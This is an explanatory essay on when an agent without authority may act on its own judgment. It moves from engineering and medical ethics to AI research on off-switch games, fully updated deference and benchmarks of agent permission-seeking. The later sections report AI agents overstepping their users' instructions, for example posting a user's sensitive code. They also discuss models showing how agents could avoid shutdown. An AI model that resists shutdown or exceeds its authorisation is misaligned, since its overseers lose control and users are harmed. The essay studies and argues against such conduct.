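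Reporting may conflict with an engineer's duty to keep a client's affairs confidential. In a 1989 case, the NSPE's ethics board considered an engineer inspecting the structure of an occupied apartment building. The owner told him in confidence that the electrical and mechanical systems broke safety rules. The engineer was not an expert on those systems, and he mentioned the conversation only briefly in a confidential report. The board read the confidentiality rule together with the duty to protect the public and concluded that he should have told the authorities. He lacked the competence to assess the systems and the authority to order repairs, but he could still tell an inspector what the owner had said.

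How far an engineer must go is less clear. In NSPE's *Public Health, Safety, and Welfare*, an engineer reports a danger to the insurance company that hired him, and the NSPE board has to consider whether that was enough. In another case, an engineer speaks to a town supervisor, who promises to look into it but does nothing. In a third, an engineer believes a building may collapse, though not immediately. He tells his client, recommends bracing the building, and calls a county official, who doesn't return the call. The board holds that no one standard can settle all such cases.

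Someone who gives a warning can reasonably consider how soon the harm could happen and whether the person they warned can prevent it. An insurer can refuse a claim but may have no power to close a building, so reporting only to the insurer may not protect anyone. The engineer with the unanswered call has time to write to the official and then try the state authorities. If the walls were visibly moving, he should call the emergency services and warn the people inside.

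Telling one's immediate superiors may not be enough, as the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 showed. Engineers at the company that made its booster rockets had no authority to stop the launch, but the evening before, they warned that the cold could stop the rubber seals from working. Their managers first supported them, then withdrew the objection. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that the officials who made the final decision to launch did not know about the engineers' warning or the original written recommendation against launching.

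### What someone without authority can still do

A person who lacks the authority to fix a problem can still report it in a way that makes it easier for someone else to act. If an engineer reports only that a roof "looks bad", an official can't do much with that. A useful report gives the location of the crack, how fast it is widening, what could fall and when the engineer thinks the roof will become unsafe. It should also separate what he measured from what he inferred, because an official who can't judge the engineering may want to send the measurements to someone who can. A written report is harder to forget than a phone call, and people can check it later to see who knew what.

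He can also recommend a remedy and explain what it would cost. The surgeon whose patient refuses amputation should make sure he has understood her, ask what worries him most, and tell him about any smaller operation that might help. She may find that he is afraid of the anaesthetic rather than of losing his foot. But if she exaggerates the danger to get his agreement, she is no longer leaving the decision to him.

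Preparation saves time if permission comes. The surgeon can keep an operating theatre available and ask a colleague to be ready, as long as the patient knows he can still refuse. An engineer can draw up plans for the bracing while the owner considers whether to pay for it. The preparation has to be within their authority, so the engineer shouldn't order the steel on the owner's account.

The best preparation is often to ask before the question becomes urgent. Before giving Schloendorff the ether, her doctors could have asked what she wanted them to do if the lump proved to be a tumour. A merchant can tell his agent in advance to sell any food that won't survive the journey. As with a swab, it helps to decide beforehand what to do after each possible result, and here the principal can decide while he is still available.

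Some steps to reduce the danger need no further permission. The engineer can refuse to sign the drawings, because his signature is his to give or withhold. The porter worried about the drip can stay with the patient until a nurse arrives. The stationmaster could stable the horse because he had charge of it and the step was easy to reverse. But an engineer who secretly disabled a client's machine would be taking over the decision, even if he could switch it back on later.

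If these steps fail, he can take the matter to a higher body with power over the decision, such as a building inspector, a regulator or a court. A doctor who doubts whether a patient understands the choice can ask a judge to settle the question, and can meanwhile give any urgent treatment that the law allows. In Re F, one party proposed that the court approve a sterilisation whenever a second, independent doctor supported it. Lord Goff replied that judges should listen to experts with great respect but must weigh the opinions themselves, because otherwise the court would not be doing its job.

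## Whether better judgment can replace permission

The surgeon whose patient refused amputation was right about the foot but had no right to remove it. Someone might object that permission matters only as a way of finding out what is best, so a person who already knows what is best doesn't need it. The argument goes as follows:

1. The only good reason to leave a decision to someone else is that one expects her to make it better.
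2. An agent that has learned all it can from her no longer expects her to make it better.
3. So an agent that has learned all it can from her has no reason to defer to her.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, so anyone who thinks the surgeon must still defer has to reject one of them. The second premise is not true of everyone. A family doctor could ask a transplant specialist every question she can think of and still make a worse choice than the specialist, because conversation does not transfer all of a person's skill. The argument is therefore most troubling for an agent that could learn nearly everything other people know. Its most precise version comes from research on AI safety.

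### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it isn't sure how good the action would be.

Suppose the action has a 0.6 probability of being worth 10 units to her and a 0.4 probability of being worth −20 units, and she knows which of the two it is worth.

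| | Good for her (0.6) | Bad for her (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring is worth 6 units more than the best the agent can do alone. This is exactly the value of perfect information, because her answer settles the only thing the agent doesn't know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves compare their result to Good's theorem about free evidence. They prove that, if the person always chooses correctly,

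Gain from deferring = min{P(good) × average gain if good, P(bad) × average loss if bad}

Here, an agent choosing alone can either never act, giving up an expected benefit of 0.6 × 10 = 6, or always act, doing an expected harm of 0.4 × 20 = 8. It accepts the smaller loss, 6, which deferring would avoid.

If the agent were 99% sure the action was good, the gain would be the smaller of 9.9 and 0.2, which is 0.2. If it were certain, the gain would be zero, as the second premise implies. The agent would then have no objection to deferring to someone who never made mistakes, but no reason to wait even a minute for her answer.

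### A person who makes mistakes

Now suppose the person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, whether the action is good or bad.

| Agent's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Defer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 4.6 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 8.89 |

The uncertain agent should still defer, but the agent that is 99% sure does better by acting. With this error rate, deferring is best when the probability is between 0.18 and 0.95. These limits come from the formulas used for the swab's testing range, with the person's answer in place of the swab result.

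Good's theorem applies to hearing her answer, but not to deferring to her, which means promising to obey it. If the agent that is 99% sure asks and she refuses, its confidence falls only to 92% and acting is still worth 7.5 units, so an agent that treated her answer purely as evidence would act anyway.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) makes this point with an assistant that can book an expensive hotel for Alice or ask her first. The assistant thinks the hotel is equally likely to be worth any amount to her from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5. But if the assistant mishears "yes" as "no", or the reverse, just over 1.2% of the time, this advantage disappears. Neth adds that an agent might not value Alice's answer, for instance because it is averse to risk or has imprecise probabilities.

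Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that an agent should sometimes not defer. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not give him an off switch. But an agent may also conclude that it should not defer to an adult who reasons perfectly and hasn't seen what it has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the agent has private information, the plan that is best for both agent and human sometimes has the agent avoid being switched off. Letting the two communicate does not reliably solve this, and if they can exchange only limited information, it can even make the agent defer less.

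### Fully updated deference

In the basic game, the agent can learn what the person wants only from her decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation, because an agent with other sources of information might disable the switch, use those sources, and then decide for itself. Suppose the agent that started at 0.6 could learn what she wants by watching her make many similar choices, enough for her mistakes to average out, and that this reduced the payoff by 0.5 units. Learning and then deciding alone would be worth 6 − 0.5 = 5.5 units, more than the 4.6 from deferring.

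The general form of this objection is the problem of fully updated deference. *updated deference*, an article on the forum LessWrong, considers an AI that is unsure what its ultimate aim should be and believes that people know more about this than it does. This seems to give it a good reason to let them shut it down, but a better option is to learn the aim by observing people and then pursue it without them. Once it has learned the aim, it no longer has a reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it also has a reason to avoid being shut down now, so that it will still be running when it has finished learning.

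This would be less alarming if the agent were sure to learn the right aim, but it may not. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes this as an objection by MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to the approach of Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. In its example, an AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is unsure about the colour, which it can learn from people, but has no doubts about the paperclips. It could learn everything it was built to learn and still be completely wrong about what people want.

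### Doubting the agent's certainty

One reply is that the agent's model may be wrong, so the agent should not fully trust its own certainty. Suppose that when agents like this one report 99% certainty, they are right only 90% of the time. Acting is then worth 7 units and deferring 7.9, so the agent should defer after all.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that works out a person's preferences from her orders, which are sometimes mistaken. If its model of her is right and it makes the best use of her orders, it does at least as well as a robot that always obeys. It also obeys less as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best for her. But if the model leaves out something she cares about, the robot disobeys too often and can do worse than if it had always obeyed. With one of the methods they study, a robot should obey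 nearly every first order, so they propose treating disobedience at that stage as a sign that its model is probably missing something. They conclude that designers should err on the side of obedience for now.

This is a strong reply in practice, because models of what people want are almost certain to be incomplete. But the agent has to apply the discount itself, and an agent with the wrong model may not realise that it should. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports a finding by Carey that an agent with mistaken assumptions about people's values or rationality can resist correction even though its designers built it to be uncertain. The reply also doesn't challenge either premise of the argument. It shows that many agents should not yet claim to know better, but it doesn't show what an agent should do if it does know better.

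### Keeping the agent uncertain

Designers might instead build the agent to always stay uncertain. But in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and an agent with too much uncertainty deferred more but achieved less. If the agent with good evidence for a probability of 99% had to act as if it were 60%, it would do nothing whenever it couldn't reach anyone, and would give up 9.7 units each time.

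The LessWrong article argues that even permanent uncertainty about its aim wouldn't ensure that an agent defers to people. If the agent believes that people's behaviour reveals the right aim, it can learn the aim from that behaviour and stop deferring. If it believes that their behaviour reveals nothing, it has no reason to think they would decide better. Even if people's actions are fairly good on every aim the agent considers possible, so that watching them doesn't settle which is right, a capable agent could probably find actions that are better on all of them. If nothing could ever resolve its uncertainty, it would pursue the average of the possible aims as a fixed aim. An agent that couldn't tell whether to make paperclips or staples could make half of each, and would resist interruption as much as one that was sure.

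The article suggests that the agent would need a stranger belief, namely that its conclusions about its aim will be wrong however carefully it reasons, and that people's attempt to shut it down is evidence that they are wrong. The article doesn't explain in detail how to build such an agent. The belief would also be false if the agent did know better.

### Deference as a rule

The third reply is that the agent should defer as a rule, without predicting each time whether the person would decide better. Suppose people oversee many agents that all report 99% certainty. Half are right 99% of the time, half are right only 80% of the time, and nobody can tell which are which. As before, the person who answers is wrong 10% of the time.

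| | Act at once | Defer |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable agents | 9.70 | 8.89 |
| Unreliable agents | 4.00 | 6.80 |
| Average | 6.85 | 7.85 |

The overseers do better by requiring every agent to defer, even though each reliable agent loses 0.81 units by deferring. An exception for agents that are sure would be useless, since all of them are sure. A reliable agent may know that it is reliable, but it can also see that the overseers don't know this and that an unreliable agent would make the same claim.

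Building an agent that keeps such a rule is a separate problem. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent a shutdown button from being pressed, or to get it pressed, even when doing so leaves them worse off in other ways. *The Veto Variable* describes a later proposal of his, in which the agent has no preference between running for a longer or a shorter time. Such an agent would not need to be uncertain about its aims. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a method for changing any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts correction. It also points out that the off-switch result depends on the agent already trying to serve a person's interests, which nobody knows how to guarantee.

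### Raz's account of authority

A rule of this kind still rests on the first premise, because its purpose is to get better decisions on average. The philosopher Joseph Raz developed an influential account of authority that also starts from better decisions. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), describes the problem as whether anyone can be justified in subjecting her will to someone else's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) sets out his answer in three theses:

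- **Normal justification.** The usual way to show that someone has authority over you is to show that you would probably comply better with the reasons that apply to you by following her directives than by relying on your own judgment.
- **Dependence.** Her directives should be based on reasons that already apply to you.
- **Pre-emption.** Her directive replaces those reasons in your deliberation, and you do not weigh it against them.

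Suppose a hospital requires a specialist to approve every new drug for a transplant patient. A doctor who treated this requirement as one consideration among many would prescribe without approval whenever she felt sure enough, including when she was wrong. On Raz's account, she should not reconsider whether to get approval, because the hospital already took her reasons into account when it made the rule.

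Critics object that it is irrational to ignore the facts of a particular case, and that someone can't know whether a case is an exception without thinking about the reasons she was supposed to set aside. Raz replies that she should look only for clear exceptions and follow the directive otherwise. If the specialist has obviously typed the wrong patient's name, the doctor can see the mistake without choosing the drug herself. Feeling certain does not make a case a clear exception.

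Raz therefore explains how an agent can defer to a person without judging each case again, but his usual justification for authority does not apply if the agent really knows better. If the agent would comply better with its reasons by acting alone, this justification gives the person no authority over it.

This doesn't give the agent authority over her. Placani's *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* discusses Raz's condition that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that they may be unable to do this when the authority is far more capable than they are. Raz also allows that deciding for oneself is sometimes more important than deciding well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of government psychologists who could choose better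 friends for a man than he would, though it would still be better for him to choose his own.

### Consent and equal standing

Raz's critics argue that better judgment, even when relevant, is the wrong basis for authority. Stephen Darwall gives the example of a financial adviser whose client would make more money by following all her instructions. She can tell him he is foolish to ignore them, but she can't demand that he obey. Raz can answer that a duty to follow someone's directives is different from owing her obedience, or that investing is something the client may decide for himself. The second answer again gives the client a say that does not depend on how well he invests.

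Thomas Christiano develops this point with the example of George, an opponent of the Nazis who agrees to run a chemical weapons factory for them because he will run it worse than anyone else they could appoint. George slows weapons production more by following their orders than he could otherwise, so he complies better with his own reasons by obeying. This seems to give the Nazis authority over him, which few people would accept.

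Consent theories, which go back to John Locke, hold that nobody is naturally subject to anyone else's commands, so only a person's own consent can give someone else the power to decide for her. This fits the surgeon and the patient well, and it explains why an agent gains no authority by guessing what her principal would like. As *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) says of AI agents, "A mandate is not only an inferred preference."

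The main objection to consent theories is that people can withhold consent for selfish or foolish reasons. If the state needed everyone's consent, one person could refuse to pay for a court system that protects him too. This objection is strong when the refusal harms others, but much weaker when the decision mainly affects the person who refuses.

Other accounts appeal to equal standing. When people disagree about how to run something they share, each thinks the others are mistaken, and they can't all have their way. Someone who overrides a fair vote because he knows better wrongs the others even if he is right about the policy, because he claims a power over them that they don't have over him. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues that people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator, just because he is a dictator. A chapter on the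 *public conception of political authority* makes legitimacy depend on whose decision it is, so an authority must act "in our name" and not just "for us".

These are mostly theories about states, so they don't automatically apply to a surgeon or a machine. They also don't require an agent to do whatever someone orders. But they give the agent a reason not to take over that person's decisions, regardless of who would decide better.

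A defender of the argument could save the first premise by counting respect for someone's authority as part of deciding better, but this would make the second premise false. A surgeon could learn everything the patient knows and still do worse by operating after she refuses. If "better" refers only to results such as health or money, the first premise leaves out the patient's right to refuse, which is also a reason to defer.

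Counting the lack of permission as one more harm is not enough either. Suppose the agent that is 99% sure loses 5 units for acting without permission. Acting is then worth 4.7 units and deferring 8.89, so the agent defers. But if the gains and losses from the action were ten times as large, acting would be worth 92 units and deferring 88.9. An agent that deferred only because of the 5-unit loss would therefore stop deferring when the stakes were high. Someone who thinks rights can sometimes be overridden may accept this, but she would then have to say how high the stakes must be, and who may judge whether they are that high.

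### If the agent really does know better

Suppose the agent is right to be 99% confident, the person still errs 10% of the time, and the agent has learned all it can from her. The first reply no longer applies, because the agent's confidence doesn't need to be lowered. Keeping the agent uncertain would only make it ignore good evidence.

The case for a rule holds as long as the overseers can't tell that the agent is reliable. If the agent built up a long record that they could check, and couldn't fake good behaviour during the checks, they would have less reason to make it defer. They might reasonably let it act alone on similar decisions and gain the 0.81 units each time.

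Even if an agent has better judgment than the person whose decision it is, the decision is still hers. Her authority doesn't depend on the agent being unreliable or on anyone being unable to check its judgment, so it holds even if the agent's record is perfect. The drawback is that she will sometimes refuse an action that would have been good for her. The agent can show her its record and ask for permission to make such decisions in future. If she agrees, it no longer has to wait for her answer each time. If she refuses, it still needs her permission for each decision, even though its record gave her a good reason to agree.

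## When AI agents ask and when they go beyond their instructions

AI agents now send emails, edit files and spend money for their users, so they often have to decide whether to go ahead or ask first. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) distinguishes asking for a fact, such as which of two files called final_report.pdf the user means, from asking for permission, such as whether the agent may permanently delete a file.

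An agent that lacks a fact may be able to find it without asking anyone, for example by checking which report the user opened last. An agent that lacks permission can check whether the user has already agreed and, if not, ask her. If she doesn't answer, it can take a smaller step that her request covers, such as moving the file to the Trash, where she can restore it.

Pochampally gave agents short tasks with simulated tools and answered every question they stopped to ask with "Yes, go ahead with that action." The agents acted after 117 of the 120 questions that asked only for permission, 75% of those that mixed permission with a request for information, and only a third of those about timing, since "yes" doesn't answer a question about when to act.

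### Deciding whether a question is worth asking

An agent that lacks a fact can treat a question to the user as a test and her answer as the result. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn this idea into a procedure for agents built on language models. At each turn, the agent either asks a question ("clarify") or acts ("commit"):

1. The agent lists what the user might want, and its language model gives each possibility a probability.
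2. It finds the action with the highest expected utility on those probabilities.
3. It writes a few questions that have a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.
4. For each question, the model predicts how a user with each possible aim would reply. Combined with the probabilities from step 1, this gives the chance of each answer.
5. The agent adds each imagined answer to the conversation in turn, has the model estimate the probabilities again, and finds the best action.
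6. It averages the expected utilities of those best actions, then subtracts what it could get by acting now and what the question costs the user.
7. If any question comes out above zero, the agent asks the best one and starts again with the real answer. Otherwise it acts.

Suppose a user asks for a flight to London, and the agent can book a cheap flight with a stop or a more expensive direct one. The agent estimates a 0.7 probability that she prefers the cheap one. The flight she prefers is worth 10 units to her, the other is worth 4, and the inconvenience of answering a question is equivalent to losing 0.5 units. Booking the cheap flight without asking has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 units. If the agent asks whether she minds a stop, it can book the flight she prefers, which is worth 10 units. Asking therefore gains 1.8 units, or 1.3 after subtracting the inconvenience,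 so the agent should ask. If the other flight were worth 9 units to her, asking would gain only 0.3 units, which is less than the 0.5 she would lose by answering, so the agent should book the cheap flight without asking.

A common alternative is to ask whenever the agent's confidence is below a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the agent would ask about the flight in both cases, and with a threshold of 0.6 it would ask in neither. In an example from Dong and colleagues' tests, a correct guess at an animal earned 1 unit and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10. An agent with a 90% threshold asked 17 questions to identify an alpaca, while their procedure reached the same answer after 8. In the medical case, the threshold agent stopped after 9 questions and gave the wrong diagnosis, while their procedure asked 13 and got it right.

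They chose that one pair of games to illustrate the point. For a fuller comparison, they ran both kinds of task with Gemini 2.5 Flash at five different penalties per question. They compared the procedure with the best of nine settings of the alternative methods, which included confidence thresholds and asking a fixed number of questions.

| Cost per question | Best alternative | Its score | Score of the procedure |
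|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% confidence threshold | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 90% confidence threshold | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Always ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 50% confidence threshold | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Ask nothing | 0 | −0.96 |

The procedure needed no threshold tuning and did better at the three lower costs, but it did worse at the two higher ones, where knowing when to stop matters most. At a cost of 0.20, an agent with accurate probabilities would have seen the questions weren't worth asking. The procedure's negative score there suggests that the model overestimated how much the answers would help. Dong and colleagues found its probabilities reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases.

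The paper's appendix reports lower scores for what appears to be the same test (7.38 instead of 8.64 at the lowest cost), though the procedure still beats every threshold there. With GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.01, the procedure scored 14.14 and the best threshold 11.49, but always asking up to 20 questions scored 14.40. In an online shopping test with a cost of 0.05, GPT-4.1 did slightly better by asking nothing. The procedure therefore usually beats a threshold, but a simpler rule sometimes does better.

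Dong and colleagues' method requires someone to set how much each outcome is worth and how much a question burdens the user, although they call it "parameter-free". In the tests, they set both values themselves. The method also follows the one-step rule, so it can miss two questions that are worth asking only together.

Developers can also train a model to ask better questions. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of customer service agents. They rewarded the model according to how much the user's answer raised the probability it assigned to the user's true goal. The simulated user answered only specific questions, because otherwise the model could have earned its reward with vague ones. Before training, the model asked about 4.2 questions per task and the agent succeeded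 in 14.9% of tasks, compared with 15.4% with no questions. After training, it asked 1.3 questions per task and the agent succeeded in 17.8%. The reward measures only information, so a question about a trivial preference can earn as much as one that prevents a serious mistake.

### When the answer comes too late

A user's answer to a question is worth less once the agent has done work that depends on it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that spends 30 steps building a table for a quarterly report before it realises that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters.

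Gulati and colleagues, who work at the accounting firm PwC, propose a limit on what a late answer can be worth:

Value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − share of the steps so far that depended on the missing information)

If six of an agent's first ten steps depended on the missing information and can't be undone, getting that information afterwards is worth at most 40% of what it was worth at the start.

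To measure the loss, they used 84 variants of tasks from three benchmarks. The instructions for each variant left out the goal, the input data, a constraint or some background knowledge. They gave the agent the missing information at a set point, such as after 10% of the steps it usually took with full instructions, rather than waiting for it to ask. They also ran each task with full instructions from the start and with no clarification, for more than 6,000 runs in total.

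The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on two of the benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests the use of software tools in short tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro tests repairs to real code.

| When the agent got the information | Goal, MCP-Atlas | Input, MCP-Atlas | Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | Input, SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80% | 57% | 83% | 83% |
| After 10% of the run | 78% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
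| After 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% | 92% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% | 79% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% | 79% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% | 75% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% | 63% |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal after 10% of the run raised the success rate by 38 percentage points, but learning it after 30% added only 10. These tasks took 6 to 20 steps, so the agent had to learn the goal by its first or second step to get most of the benefit. Information about the input data lost value more gradually.

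The loss was much smaller on SWE-Bench Pro, where learning the goal after 90% of the run still raised the success rate by 25 points. This may be because an agent can rewrite code that turns out to be wrong. The 25-point gain contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that any clarification after the halfway point leaves agents worse off than none. Each column covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

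Gulati and colleagues then let three models decide when to ask. Each model did 100 runs of office tasks from the third benchmark, TheAgentCompany, again with something missing from the instructions.

| Model | Runs in which it asked | Average point of first question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the run |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the run |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – |

The paper labels GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", but all the instructions were incomplete, so asking in half the runs was not obviously too often. The paper also concludes that the models asked about goals too late, but this relies on the other benchmarks, because the timing of information about the goal made no reliable difference on TheAgentCompany. Agents rarely succeeded at these tasks even with full instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked less often than GPT-5.2 but succeeded in 11% of runs, compared with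 3%. Newer models have since replaced all three, and the figures are better evidence about the value of asking early than about how often current models ask.

### Judging when permission is needed

DelegationBench tests whether models recognise when they need permission, even if they already know every relevant fact. It contains 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse.

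Pochampally designed 48 pairs of scenarios, with the two scenarios in each pair meant to differ in only one way. In one pair, the agent proposes the same calendar change in both scenarios, but one user has told it to move a meeting to 3 p.m. and the other has asked it only to look for conflicts and report back. In another pair, the agent moves an unneeded image to the Trash in one scenario and deletes it permanently in the other. Ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, judged every scenario five times.

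| What changed within the pair | Change in how often models chose to act |
|---|---|
| The user had asked for something narrower | Down 78 to 100 percentage points |
| The action could not be undone | Down 17 to 63 points |
| A mistake would be more costly | Down 0 to 65 points |
| Other people would see the result | Between down 17 and up 2 points |

Every model was much less likely to act when the user had not asked for the action. Whether the action could be undone also affected every model's choices. But 13 of the 24 pairs about reversibility and stakes also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. Removing those pairs changed some results a lot. The effect of higher stakes fell from 42 points to 12 for GPT-5.6 Sol and rose to 100 for Claude Opus 4.8. The figures for reversibility and stakes are therefore rough, and the remaining pairs cover only a few kinds of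 situation.

Three computer science students also labelled the scenarios, and they often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.54 on whether the agent should act and 0.44 on which of the four responses was right, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They were also more willing than the models to let the agent go beyond the request. In 8 of the 12 scenarios where the user had asked for something narrower, most of them thought the agent should act.

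Under the law of agency, the test is what an agent could reasonably believe the principal wanted, and here three students with similar training read the same words differently. A model that disagrees with their majority is therefore not necessarily wrong. The closest model agreed with the majority on 73% of scenarios, while each student agreed with the other two on 74% to 80%. Finding out what a particular user wants may be more useful than training every agent on the average of a few people's opinions.

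Pochampally also shows that a system can get a high agreement score without responding to most of the differences that ought to matter. He wrote a simple rule that asked for permission if the scenario contained certain risky-sounding words, and asked for a fact if it contained phrases suggesting that one was missing. The rule agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did, but its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. He wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, so the comparison with the models isn't fair.

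### Asking less in action than in judgment

The models were more cautious when judging a proposed action than when carrying out a task themselves. Pochampally gave them 48 of the same scenarios as tasks, with simulated tools and the option to ask the user. Every model asked less often than it had said it should. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgments but asked in only 4.2% of its attempts. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the figures were 40.0% and 6.7%.

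The two tests differed in several ways, so comparing them doesn't show why the models asked less. A model judging an action was given a description of it and a list of responses that included asking for permission, while a model doing the task had to come up with the action on its own, without any reminder that it might need permission. It may also have chosen a safer action that didn't need permission, although most of the tool calls that human reviewers checked did carry out the action Pochampally had in mind.

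Even when models were only judging, the wording of the question affected their answers. Pochampally presented the same decisions in five formats, such as a list of options or an open question. Changing the format moved GPT-OSS-20B's rate of acting by up to 52.5 points, but Claude Opus 4.8's by only 4.2. A developer who wants to know how often an agent will ask should therefore watch it work, because its questionnaire answers may suggest a very different rate.

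Models did much better when a written policy settled whether to act or ask. Three of them decided correctly in 97% to 100% of these cases, and their only mistakes were six unnecessary questions. The difficulty in the other scenarios therefore seems to be working out what the user has permitted, not following a clear limit.

### Going beyond the request

An agent that doesn't ask may still do only what the user wanted. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents do more than that. Its benchmark, AuthorizationBench, starts from 44 real cases in which an agent went beyond its user's instructions. In one task, a user asks an agent to find out why her program won't compile and to consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix, but also posts some of her sensitive code in a reply from her account.

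Zhang and colleagues expanded the 44 cases into 286 tasks. For each task, they wrote down the instruction, what counted as finishing and which actions went beyond the instruction. The software didn't block those actions, so staying within the instruction was up to the agent. The agent could at any time contact a simulated user, who would refuse any proposal that went beyond the instruction. They ran every task with four models, at low and high reasoning effort, in three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs.

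Agents went beyond their authorisation in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in the same agent program. Among runs that completed the task, the rate was almost the same, at 19.1%. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the runs. A human reviewer checked 100 of its judgments and agreed with 97.

Overall, more reasoning barely changed the rate of overstepping, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. For some combinations of model and program, the rate fell by as much as 5.9 percentage points or rose by as much as 5.6, but none of these changes was statistically reliable. One explanation is that thinking longer can't supply permission the user never gave, just as it can't supply a fact missing from a mathematics problem. Thinking longer could still have helped models recognise more often that they needed to ask,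 but it didn't reduce overstepping on average.

Zhang and colleagues also compared versions of tasks that differed in one respect. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the unauthorised action would directly harm someone's safety or privacy and in 20.8% when it would not, a difference that could be due to chance. They overstepped more often under ordinary pressures from the task (23.5%) than when malicious instructions had been planted in it (17.6%). Developers who test only for harmful results or deliberate attacks would therefore miss much of this behaviour.

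Agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs and in 21.6% of the others, a difference that remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, agent program, reasoning effort and subject of the task. But asking may not have caused the difference, because some tasks may make the limits of the instructions more obvious, which would lead agents both to ask and to hold back. Testing whether asking itself helps would require making agents ask in a random half of the runs. Even if asking explained the whole difference, agents that always asked would still overstep in about one run in seven, perhaps because they asked about the wrong thing.

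Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one. That rate holds for their tasks but may be much lower for everyday requests, because they built the tasks from cases in which agents had already gone wrong and added pressures that might lead an agent to do so again. However, they will have missed some unauthorised actions, because they counted only those they had listed in advance. The 44 original cases, drawn from sources such as news reports and online forums, show that the problem occurs outside the laboratory but not how often.

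### Users who write their own rules

Since models follow clear rules well, users might set the limits in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day of travel. Seven of the actions went beyond what the day's tasks required, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

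One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on actions that a language model had flagged for review, which included all seven unnecessary ones. A third group first wrote a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | Model chose what to ask | Wrote their own rules |
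|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests for a decision, per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unnecessary actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the fewest unnecessary actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. When the assistant asked about an unnecessary action, they approved it 133 of 199 times (67%). The people who decided on everything approved the same actions only 40% of the time.

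Part of this gap could arise because people who chose "never" for private information weren't asked about private messages, which left more permissive people to decide. But that can't explain all of it, because 60% of all unnecessary actions in the group still went ahead, even counting those that "never" rules blocked. People who had written rules may have assumed that any request reaching them had already passed a check, though the experiment didn't test this.

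Approval was not necessarily a mistake either. An action is authorised once the user agrees to it, and all 31 people whom the assistant asked about calling the airport to confirm the flight said yes, perhaps because they found the call useful. It is harder to explain why 17 of 23 people let the assistant read private messages, compared with only 12 of 34 in the group that decided on everything. The messages were imaginary, though, and people might be more careful with their own.

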